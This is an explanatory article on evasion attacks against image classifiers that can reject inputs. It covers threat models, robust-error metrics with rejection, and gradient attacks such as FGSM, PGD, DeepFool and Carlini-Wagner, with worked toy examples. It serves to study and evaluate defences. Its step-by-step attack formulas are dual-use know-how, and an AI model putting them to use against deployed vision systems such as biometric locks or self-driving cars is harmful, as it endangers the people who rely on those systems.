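# Evasion Attacks on Image Classifiers That Can Reject Inputs

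## Image classifiers, evasion attacks and the option to reject

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers train it on labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker alters the image rather than the model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier misclassifies it.

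Some classifiers can also decline to answer. Researchers call this rejection, or abstention, and write it as ⊥. Rejection changes the attacker's task, because a misclassification doesn't help the attacker if the classifier rejects the altered image. The attacker now needs an accepted error, an image that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. Or the attacker may want a forced rejection, in which the classifier rejects an altered image whose original it accepted and classified correctly. Research on evasion and research on rejection developed separately, and the research on rejection began decades earlier.

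### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a grey image holds one level from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. Programs usually divide these levels by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. For example, a grey image of four pixels might have levels 51 and 102 in the top row and 153 and 204 in the bottom row. Dividing by 255 gives x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.4, x₃ = 0.6 and x₄ = 0.8.

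From these values the classifier computes one score per class, the logit. A deep neural network does this through many layers of arithmetic. A toy classifier with classes A, B and C can do it in one step:

- logit of A = 1.6 − 6x₁ + 5x₂ − 4x₃ + 2.5x₄
- logit of B = 1.4 + 6x₁ − 5x₂ + 4x₃ − 2.5x₄
- logit of C = 0

For the toy image, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Here e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the most probable class, A, with a confidence of 0.67. The probabilities always add up to one, so softmax by itself cannot indicate that none of the classes fits.

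### The input gradient and the size of a change

An attacker can use the input gradient, which is the gradient with respect to the pixels, to decide which pixels to change and in which direction. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which some output changes as that pixel's value rises. The attacker computes it with the parameters held fixed, unlike in training, where the image is fixed and the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters.

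To make B overtake A, the attacker has to raise the logit of B minus the logit of A, which starts at −1. The input gradient of this difference is (12, −10, 8, −5), so the attacker should brighten the first and third pixels and darken the other two. The gradient is the same for every image in this toy classifier, but in a deep network it varies from image to image, so an attacker has to recompute it as the image changes.

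Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the pixels to a perturbation budget, ε, measured with a norm. The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and the L∞ norm is the largest single difference. A common choice is ε = 8/255 in L∞, which lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels. If the attacker moves all four toy pixels by 8 levels in the directions above, the gap between the logits rises by 35 × 8/255 ≈ 1.10, just enough to put B ahead. Moving only the first pixel also works, but it takes 22 levels.

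| Change to the toy image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels by 8 levels | 4 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| First pixel by 22 levels | 1 | 22/255 ≈ 0.086 | 22/255 ≈ 0.086 |

The second attack is smaller in L0 but larger in the other two norms, so a claim about robustness means little without a stated norm. The attacker must also keep every pixel value in the valid range of 0 to 255.

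Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels.
- SVHN holds colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, each 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, also 32 × 32, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its usual benchmark has 1,000 classes.

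The number of values in an image matters because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on a logit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255 changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.74, compared with 0.063 for the toy image under the same L∞ budget.

### Where evasion attacks came from

The first targets of evasion attacks were spam filters. In early 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming described how to use one filter to beat another. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added, then trained a second filter on the copies that got through to find the best words to add. The same year, Domingos (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data is unaffected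 by what the data miner does, which is false in spam and fraud detection.

Most of these early attacks targeted linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as the toy classifier does. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes the usual method, which was to start by changing the words that the filter weighted most heavily. A linear classifier's weights are its input gradient, so this was already a gradient attack, though it wasn't called one. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples.

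Work from the same year undermined that hope. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with a wide margin) and small neural networks by following the gradient. Their procedure starts from the original input and takes a small step that lowers the classifier's score for the true class. If the step exceeds the allowed distance, the procedure moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling. They continued past the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, to find examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because a designer could defeat an example that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

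On MNIST, the attack turned a "3" into an image that a linear support vector machine classified as a "7", but the image looked little like a 7 unless the search included an extra term called mimicry. This term pulls the search towards regions where the training data of the target class is dense. In the PDF experiments, the attacker could only add keywords to a file, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. An attacker who could not see the model did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 samples labelled by the target. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left the search no slope to follow. With the mimicry term, the attack succeeded far more often. This looks like an early case of gradient masking, where useless gradients make adversarial examples harder to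 find without removing them.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the change to appear in the background or in the structure of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The team named the altered images adversarial examples. The follow-up paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), lists other findings that strengthened the result: the same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, and shallow softmax models were also vulnerable.

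Biggio and Roli object to an assumption inherited from this work, that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but an attacker with a budget would rather use all of it to push the wrong class's confidence as high as possible. The difference is large for a classifier that rejects uncertain inputs, because the smallest successful change tends to stop where the classifier is least sure.

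The standard defence is adversarial training, which Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, write as a minimum over a maximum. For each training image, an inner search looks for the altered image within the budget that gives the highest loss (a measure of how badly the model does on the correct label). An outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of those worst losses. Finding the inner maximum is intractable for neural networks in general, so in practice a gradient attack approximates it, and the model learns to resist the examples that this attack can find. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow to make this practical. Adversarial training aims to make the classifier label altered images correctly but does not by itself let it reject them, and Kato and colleagues set out to add that option.

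### The separate history of rejection

The formal study of rejection goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow assigned a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed amount c to a rejection. If the true probability of each class given the image is known, answering with the most probable class has an expected penalty of one minus that class's probability. Rejecting therefore minimizes the expected penalty whenever the top probability is at most 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives in this form for any number of classes. With c = 0.2, the rejection threshold is 0.8.

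With two classes, the penalty c for rejecting an input must be below 1/2 for rejection to be useful. The more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2, so predicting it gives an expected loss of at most 1/2, and rejecting at a penalty of 1/2 or more never reduces that loss. If c = 0, the classifier can reject every input without penalty. With ten classes, the highest probability can be as low as 0.1, so rejection might reduce the expected loss even when c is above 1/2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues still keep c below 1/2 in this case, because rejection is then the better choice whenever the classifier has less than an even chance of being right.

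With c = 0.4 the threshold is 0.6, so the classifier accepts the original toy image at 0.67. After the attack on all four pixels, B is the most probable class, but its probability is only 0.47. The classifier therefore rejects the altered image, and the attack fails, at least in this crude form.

The optimality of Chow's rule implies little about security, because it assumes true probabilities and images drawn from a fixed source. Softmax outputs are estimates, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the rule loses its justification once the scores are estimated from data. An attacker makes this problem worse by changing the estimates while the content of the image, and therefore the right answer, stays the same.

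In many applications, nobody can name a sensible c. Selective classification avoids the need for one by describing a rejecting classifier by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs. If a classifier accepts 900 of 1,000 images and gets 18 of the 900 wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. The designer can maximise coverage while keeping risk under a target, or minimise risk at a required coverage. One practical method, by Geifman and El-Yaniv and summarised in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), takes a trained network with some measure of its uncertainty and searches only for the threshold. Raising a threshold on confidence usually lowers the risk, but it also reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged. Both measures are averages over ordinary images, so they are weak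 evidence of how the classifier will handle the worst image an attacker can produce.

In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort images of the known classes and also reject images of classes that were absent from training. A confidence threshold is a weak way to reject such images. For example, the toy classifier assigns class A a probability above 0.999 when an image's left column is black and its right column is white, whether or not any training image looked like that. Hendrickx and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fact that most classifiers learn how likely each class is given an image, but learn little about how likely the image itself is. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs generally requires some measure of their similarity to the training data.

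### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and manipulated images

A digit classifier may have reason to reject a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. More training data would not help, because the scrawl itself is ambiguous. The classifier may also have reason to reject a photograph of a shoe, which is clear but not a digit. The survey calls the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

A manipulated image, such as a clear "3" altered so that the classifier reads a "7", fits neither description well. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples among the causes of novelty, which is only partly reasonable, because a person still sees an ordinary "3", every pixel is close to its value in a genuine image, and the attacker can aim for high confidence in the wrong class. Biggio and Roli report a test on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 household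 objects. A rule that rejected images whose internal features lay far from the training examples helped only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the target class, even though the image still looked nothing like that class.

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argue that whether to reject a manipulated image or try to classify it correctly depends on who sent the image and who receives the decision. If the attacker supplied the image from a private collection, no honest party needs the correct label, and a biometric lock should refuse entry. If someone tampered with a patient's X-ray on its way to the classifier, an honest party does need a diagnosis, but Miller and colleagues would still reject the image and take a new scan. The choice is harder when a new image is not available or when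 stopping causes problems of its own. They suggest that a self-driving car that detects an attack on its vision should pull over and wait for instructions, but some attackers may only want to stop the car.

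## What counts as a successful attack when the classifier may reject

With a rejection threshold of 0.6, the toy classifier rejects the image whose four pixels the attacker changed by 8 levels. The attack has failed if the attacker wanted the answer B, but it has succeeded if A was the right answer and the attacker only wanted to stop the classifier from giving it. Counting successful attacks therefore requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute because an attacker with no limits could tamper with the network's parameters.

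### The attacker's goal

Let x be a clean image, y its true class, x′ an altered version and f(x′) the classifier's output, which is either a class or ⊥. For classifiers that always answer, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack by f(x′) ≠ y and a targeted attack by f(x′) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose. The targeted definition still works when the classifier can reject. The untargeted one does not, because ⊥ also differs from y and a rejection would pass for a misclassification. The possible goals are now:

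- an untargeted accepted error, where f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥
- a targeted accepted error, where f(x′) = t for a chosen wrong class t
- a forced rejection, where f(x) = y but f(x′) = ⊥

General security taxonomies cover the first two but don't fully cover the last, forced rejection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes integrity violations, in which the attacker makes a system produce the predictions they want, from availability breakdowns, in which the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to it. It classifies evasion as an integrity violation, and the availability attacks it describes for classifiers use poisoned training data, altered parameters or queries that increase energy use and delay. A forced rejection uses the method of an evasion attack but has the effect of an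 availability breakdown, so a tester who checks the taxonomy one category at a time could easily miss it.

The definitions also assume that the attacker knows the true class y. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that intercepts other people's images cannot know their true classes. If the classifier would have misclassified the clean image, changing its answer might correct the error. The measures below ignore this limitation, so they slightly overstate the attacker's success.

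### What the attacker knows and may change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes three attackers who face a classifier with a detector, a separate function that rejects inputs it scores as likely to be adversarial. The zero-knowledge attacker may know every parameter of the classifier but doesn't know that the detector exists, and so attacks only the classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. The same distinctions apply to a rejection rule built into the classifier.

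An attack is a weak test of a defence if the attacker is unaware of the rejection rule. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues note in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that such attacks tend to produce images in the regions where the classifier rejects, so they may rarely succeed even against a poor defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this attacker. They add that Carlini and Wagner included it in their 2017 paper only to show that some defences fail even then, and now regret not saying so explicitly.

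Their alternative is to follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A secret rejection threshold is easy to replace, but it looks like a bad candidate because an attacker who can submit images and see which ones the classifier rejects can work out roughly where the threshold lies. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence, in their definition of white-box attacks.

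Most threat models limit the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, assuming that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. An attack must respect the limits that the defender stated. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with an L∞ change of 0.1 may be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

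Different goals can require very different perturbation budgets. In the toy classifier with a threshold of 0.6, moving every pixel by 3 grey levels lowers the probability of A to 0.58 and forces a rejection. To cause an accepted error, the attacker must move every pixel by 13 levels, which raises the probability of B to 0.62. If the classifier had to answer, 8 levels would be enough to cause an error, so in this example the option to reject makes errors harder to cause but also gives the attacker an easier goal, forcing a rejection.

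### Robust error with and without free rejections

The usual measure for classifiers that always answer is the standard robust error. If Pr is the probability over images drawn at random with their labels, and "within ε" includes the clean image itself, it is

S(ε) = Pr( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ).

The word "some" makes this a worst-case measure. Random testing is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. An attacker, however, can search for that one failure. Completing this search is usually intractable, so an experiment with a finite set of attacks gives only a lower bound on the error.

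Applied to a classifier that rejects, S(ε) treats every rejection as an error, including the rejection of a heavily altered image. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a more lenient measure, the robust error with rejection:

T(ε) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ within ε of x ).

The classifier must accept the clean image and label it correctly. It may then reject altered versions of that image, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts an altered version and mislabels it. Tramèr's theorems use this definition to relate robustness with rejection at distance ε to robustness without rejection at distance ε/2.

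Suppose someone tests a classifier on 1,000 images. Without any attack, it misclassifies 50 and rejects another 50. For 300 of the remaining 900, an attacker can find a perturbation of size at most ε that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. Of the other 600, the attacker can make the classifier reject 150 with a perturbation of at most ε/4, and 250 more only with a larger one, up to ε. The classifier accepts and correctly labels the last 200 under every perturbation up to ε.

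T(ε) is (50 + 50 + 300)/1,000, or 40%. S(ε) also includes the 400 images on which the attacker can force a rejection but not an error, which brings it to 80%. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 60% if only errors count as successful attacks, and 20% if forced rejections count too.

### Charging for rejections by distance

T(ε) counts rejecting a clean image as a full error, but doesn't count rejecting the same image after one pixel changes by one grey level. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this matters in practice. It tests CCAT, a training method meant to let a confidence threshold reject even kinds of attack that were absent from training. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.50% by Tramèr's definition. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected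 at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, or about 5 grey levels.

Their remedy is to choose a fraction α between 0 and 1 and count rejections as errors only within αε:

Whether a rejection counts as a successful attack depends on how much the attacker changed the input. Let x be an input with true label y, let f be the classifier, and let ⊥ denote rejection. If the perturbed input x′ is within αε of x, where α is between 0 and 1, the attack succeeds when f either misclassifies x′ or rejects it. If x′ is farther away but still within ε, the attack succeeds only when f accepts x′ and misclassifies it. The robust error is the probability that at least one successful attack exists, R(α) = Pr( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within αε of x, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ within ε of x ).

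Accepted errors count over the whole budget whatever α is. At α = 0 only the rejection of clean images counts, so R(0) = T(ε). At α = 1 every rejection within the budget counts, so R(1) = S(ε). Between these ends, R(α) can only rise or stay level. Here is how the 1,000 images contribute at three points on the curve:

| Images | α = 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified clean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
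| Rejected clean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted error possible within ε | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Forced rejection possible within ε/4 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Forced rejection possible only beyond ε/4 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Always accepted and correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R(α) | 40% | 55% | 80% |

The choice of α can change which of two classifiers looks better. A classifier that never rejects has a flat curve, because there are no rejections to count. If its standard robust error were 60%, it would do worse than the classifier in the table at α = 0 and α = 1/4, but much better at α = 1.

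A user who knows what rejections cost can reduce the curve to one number. Chow's rule charges the same amount c for every rejection, and so does the classical loss in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025). Chen and colleagues instead use a rejection loss ℓ(r) that depends on r, the distance between the clean image and the rejected one. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. They work with two examples:

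- The step loss is ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls in a straight line when t = 1 and drops faster near zero when t is larger.

For each image, the attacker picks the x′ within ε that gives the highest loss. An accepted error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of ℓ(r), and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The total robust loss L is the average of this highest loss over all images. With the step loss, L equals R(α₀), which is 55% in the example when α₀ = 1/4.

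Computing the ramp loss requires the actual distances. Suppose the nearest rejection lies at ε/4 for each of the 150 images and at 3ε/4 for each of the 250. With t = 1, these rejections incur losses of 3/4 and 1/4, so the total robust loss is 0.40 + 0.15 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.575. With t = 2, the losses fall to 9/16 and 1/16, and the total is 0.50.

Chen and colleagues prove a lemma that gets such totals directly from the curve. If ℓ never rises, is differentiable almost everywhere, and satisfies ℓ(0) = 1 and ℓ(ε) = 0, then

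L = −∫ R(α) dℓ(αε), with α running from 0 to 1.

The proof starts from the nearest rejection of each image, which always has the highest loss because ℓ never rises with distance. As α grows, R(α) goes up by the share of images whose nearest rejection lies at distance αε and which allow no accepted error. Weighting each increase by ℓ(αε) and adding R(0) gives the total loss, and integration by parts turns that sum into the formula. For the ramp loss with t = 1, the formula is the area under the curve. In the example this is 0.40 × 1/4 + 0.55 × 1/2 + 0.80 × 1/4 = 0.575, as before.

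A tester can publish the curve without knowing how harmful a rejection will be in later use. Chen and colleagues recommend this, and they measured their own curves at ten values of α. Their MNIST results at a budget of 0.4 show how misleading a single number can be. With the step loss at α₀ = 0, CCAT had a total robust loss of 0.245, against 1.000 for an ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. With α₀ = 0.05, CCAT's loss was 0.994, and its advantage almost disappeared, because rejecting inputs perturbed by up to a twentieth of the budget now counted as an error.

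### A classifier that rejects everything

A useful check on any such measure is to apply it to a classifier that outputs ⊥ for every image. This classifier is useless, but no attack can make it produce an accepted error. Its standard robust error is 100%. T(ε) is also 100% because the classifier gets every clean image wrong, so its accuracy by Tramèr's definition is 0%. Tramèr included the clean-image condition to handle this case.

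Sotgiu and colleagues use a different convention. At ε = 0, they count a rejection as an error. For every larger ε, they treat all test images as adversarial and count an image as correct if the classifier either rejects it or gives it its original class. A classifier that rejects everything therefore has an accuracy of 0% at ε = 0 and 100% at every larger ε.

Sotgiu and colleagues' results are still meaningful. They set the threshold so that the classifier rejects 10% of unperturbed images, which rules out the degenerate case, and they report rejection rates alongside accuracy. Against the same worst-case attacker, the two conventions disagree only about images that the classifier rejects when unperturbed and that no perturbation within ε can get accepted with a wrong label. The 1,000-image example has at most 50 such images, so accuracy would be 60% by Tramèr's convention and between 60%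 and 65% by Sotgiu and colleagues'. The gap can never exceed the false rejection rate, but accuracy under attack is close to worthless if that rate isn't reported.

Another option is to use two separate error rates. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) defines a nominal error, the share of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies or rejects, and an adversarial error, the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. A classifier that rejects everything has an adversarial error of 0 and a nominal error of 1.

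For two classes, they prove that this trade-off is unavoidable if the decision boundary stays fixed. When the designer enlarges the rejection region, clean inputs in the added part that were classified correctly become nominal errors, and perturbed inputs there that were misclassified no longer count as adversarial errors. Nominal error therefore rises and adversarial error falls, provided the added part contains some inputs of each kind. The proof holds the distribution of perturbed inputs fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the new region and might recover some of the lost adversarial errors. The attacker still can't do better than before, because any misclassified input that the classifier accepts after the enlargement was also accepted before it. Neither error measure includes forced rejections.

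Some recent papers on detectors use other denominators. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an end-to-end accuracy that counts clean images the system accepts and classifies correctly, plus adversarial images it blocks. A system that rejects everything therefore scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each. The measure also gives no credit for accepting an adversarial image and labelling it correctly. This is a drawback because, as *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes, adversarially trained models classify more than half of adversarial inputs correctly on CIFAR-10. That paper concludes that a classifier should reject the inputs it would misclassify, whether they are clean or adversarial.

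Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report a bypass rate, which is the share of successful targeted attacks on the classifier that the detector then accepts. They attack only images that the classifier gets right, and they set the detector to reject about 5% of clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, the bypass rate was 57% under an attack designed with knowledge of the detector. This rate is not directly comparable with a robust error because it is a share of successful attacks, not of all test images. In the 1,000-image example, suppose an attacker could fool the underlying classifier on all 900 images that it gets right and accepts. At most 300 of those attacks could also get past the rejection rule, so the bypass rate could not exceed 33%, while T(ε) is 40%.

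### When a rejection is costly

T(ε) suits cases where rejecting an altered image harms no legitimate user, such as the biometric lock when the attacker supplied the image. It doesn't suit the lock if someone can tamper with images of legitimate users, because forcing a rejection then locks those users out.

It is harder to decide whether a rejection counts as a successful attack when the image is a traffic sign. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving system that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may have no suitable response, so a person has to step in and adjust the speed. Al Makdah and colleagues describe a similar handover, in which a human takes control because the car's classification of an object is uncertain, but they present it as the safe outcome. The two accounts are compatible, because handing over is better than misreading the sign and worse than reading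 it correctly. How much worse depends on whether anyone is ready to take over. In this case an honest party does need the right answer. The attacker's knowledge is also different, according to Miller and colleagues, because someone who modifies a real road sign can see what it says, while someone who intercepts an image usually doesn't know what it shows.

If such an attacker only wants to stop traffic, the 40% in the example is badly misleading. The attacker can force the classifier to reject at least 400 of the 900 images that it accepts and labels correctly when they are clean. S(ε), at 80%, is the better measure because it includes both the misread signs and the stopped cars.

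Chen and colleagues argue that rejection should incur a smaller loss at larger distances because a classifier ought to recognise a slightly altered sign, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. This seems a reasonable way to judge how far the classifier is at fault, but it is less convincing as a measure of harm, because a car that stops in traffic causes the same trouble however many grey levels the attacker changed. For a user who cares mainly about such stops, the most relevant part of the curve is the right-hand end, near α = 1. The loss also does not depend on what the image shows. Chen and colleagues mention losses that depend on the input as well as the distance, which could make the loss for rejecting a stop sign larger than for rejecting a parking sign, but they leave these for future work.

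## Gradient attacks and why they end in the rejection region

A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient, and most white-box attacks use it to search for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong. These attacks differ mainly in what they optimise. Researchers designed the best-known ones for classifiers that always answer, where an image that barely crosses the decision boundary counts as a success. A classifier that rejects inputs it classifies with low confidence will reject those images.

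### Two ways to set up the search

Let δ be the perturbation, so that the altered image is x′ = x + δ. One kind of attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The other kind fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss inside it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss J is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. For the toy image, p_y is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. After the change of 8 grey levels, p_y falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.85.

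Minimising the perturbation gives a distance for every image, so one run shows how accuracy falls at every budget. Maximising the loss needs a new run for each ε, but it is the easier problem. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why. The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y is nonlinear, and ordinary gradient descent can't search over such a constraint, so attackers add it to the objective as a penalty and then have to tune the penalty's weight. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε only confines the search to a simple shape around x. (A detector brings the difficulty back, because evading it is a second nonlinear condition.)

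An exact search is intractable for large networks, so the distance that a minimum-distance attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Croce and Hein (2019) found in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated this minimum.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes a single step:

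x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and moves each pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For the toy image, the gradient of the cross-entropy is about (3.5, −2.9, 2.3, −1.4), so FGSM with ε = 8/255 makes the same change of 8 levels per pixel as before.

Using only the signs of the gradient makes sense under an L∞ budget. If a score is linear in the pixels with weights w, the attacker can change it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, by moving every pixel value as far as allowed. FGSM therefore finds the strongest attack within the budget for logistic regression, the linear two-class model. In a deep network, the gradient describes the score only near x, and a step of size ε may go well beyond that region.

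A single step can still produce very confident errors. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Many of the maxout network's errors would probably pass a confidence threshold of 0.9. However, the budget was large, and the step always used all of it, even if a smaller change would have been enough.

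Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L∞ version as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Each iteration has three parts:

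1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value so that it is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and shortens the total perturbation whenever it exceeds ε. Attackers usually run the search from several random points within the budget, since a single run may end at a poor local maximum.

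Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs often ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much larger losses than PGD does. The conjecture concerns the loss on the true class, however, and the classifier can still reject an image with a large loss.

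### DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and FAB

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, developed, looks for the smallest perturbation in L2. It starts from a fact about linear classifiers with two classes. If the sign of g(x) = w·x + b decides the class, the nearest point on the boundary lies straight along the weight vector, and the perturbation that reaches it is

δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂², with length |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

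A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool approximates it with a linear model at the current image, takes the step that would reach that model's boundary, and repeats until the class changes. These steps often converge to a point on the network's boundary, so DeepFool finishes by multiplying the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between the logits by the length of that gap's gradient, then moves the input towards the nearest one. In the toy classifier, the estimated distances are 1/18.2 ≈ 0.055 for B and 2/9.1 ≈ 0.219 for C. The attack therefore moves towards B and reaches the boundary, where A and B each have a probability of 0.45, with a smaller L2 change than the FGSM attack's 0.063.

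On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Measuring in L2 favours DeepFool because FGSM works with an L∞ budget, but the choice of norm alone is unlikely to explain a roughly 25-fold difference.

DeepFool has no incentive to stay near the original image once it has taken its first step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead put the distance into the objective. Their L2 attack chooses a target class t and solves

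minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), with h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The penalty h falls as the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others. Once the target leads by κ, the penalty stops falling, and any further change to the image only adds to the distance. The parameter κ is called the confidence, although it is a margin between logits and can be any non-negative number.

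The weight c sets the importance of misclassification relative to distance. If c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged. If it is too large, the first steps move mainly towards the target class, and the altered image ends up farther from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They keep pixels in the valid range by optimising a variable v and setting each altered pixel to (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1.

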